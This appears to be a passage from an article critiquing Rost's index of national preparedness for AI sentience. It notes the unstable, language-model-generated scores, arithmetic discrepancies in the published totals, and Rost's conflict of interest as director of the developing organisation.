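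Rost acknowledges that the scores are unstable. Across repeated runs, the Netherlands' overall score ranged from 30.4 to 50.3, so its best result was higher than the United Kingdom's published score. He advises readers to rely on the broad tiers and to treat rankings within them as indicative. When he tested other weightings, moderate changes barely affected the order, but the underlying scores could still be wrong. No independent raters scored the same jurisdictions blind, and the language models' knowledge may be out of date or weaker for some regions. Because the overall score is an average, strong research can also offset unprepared professions. Rost accepts that some people might object to the whole exercise, because preparing for AI sentience could encourage people to attribute it to machines too early.

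The published scores are also inconsistent. Applying the weights to the category scores gives the United States 43.5 instead of 45.25, and gives Japan 43.95, which would move Japan from fourth place to third. Rost warns that rounding may cause small discrepancies, but rounding each category to a whole number can change the overall score by at most half a point.

Rost discloses that he directs the organisation that developed the index. He also urges legislators to change the law, and the Action Fund lobbies governments on the same subject, so low scores support his case. He has published the scores and the scoring criteria, so researchers with no stake in the result could grade the governments again.
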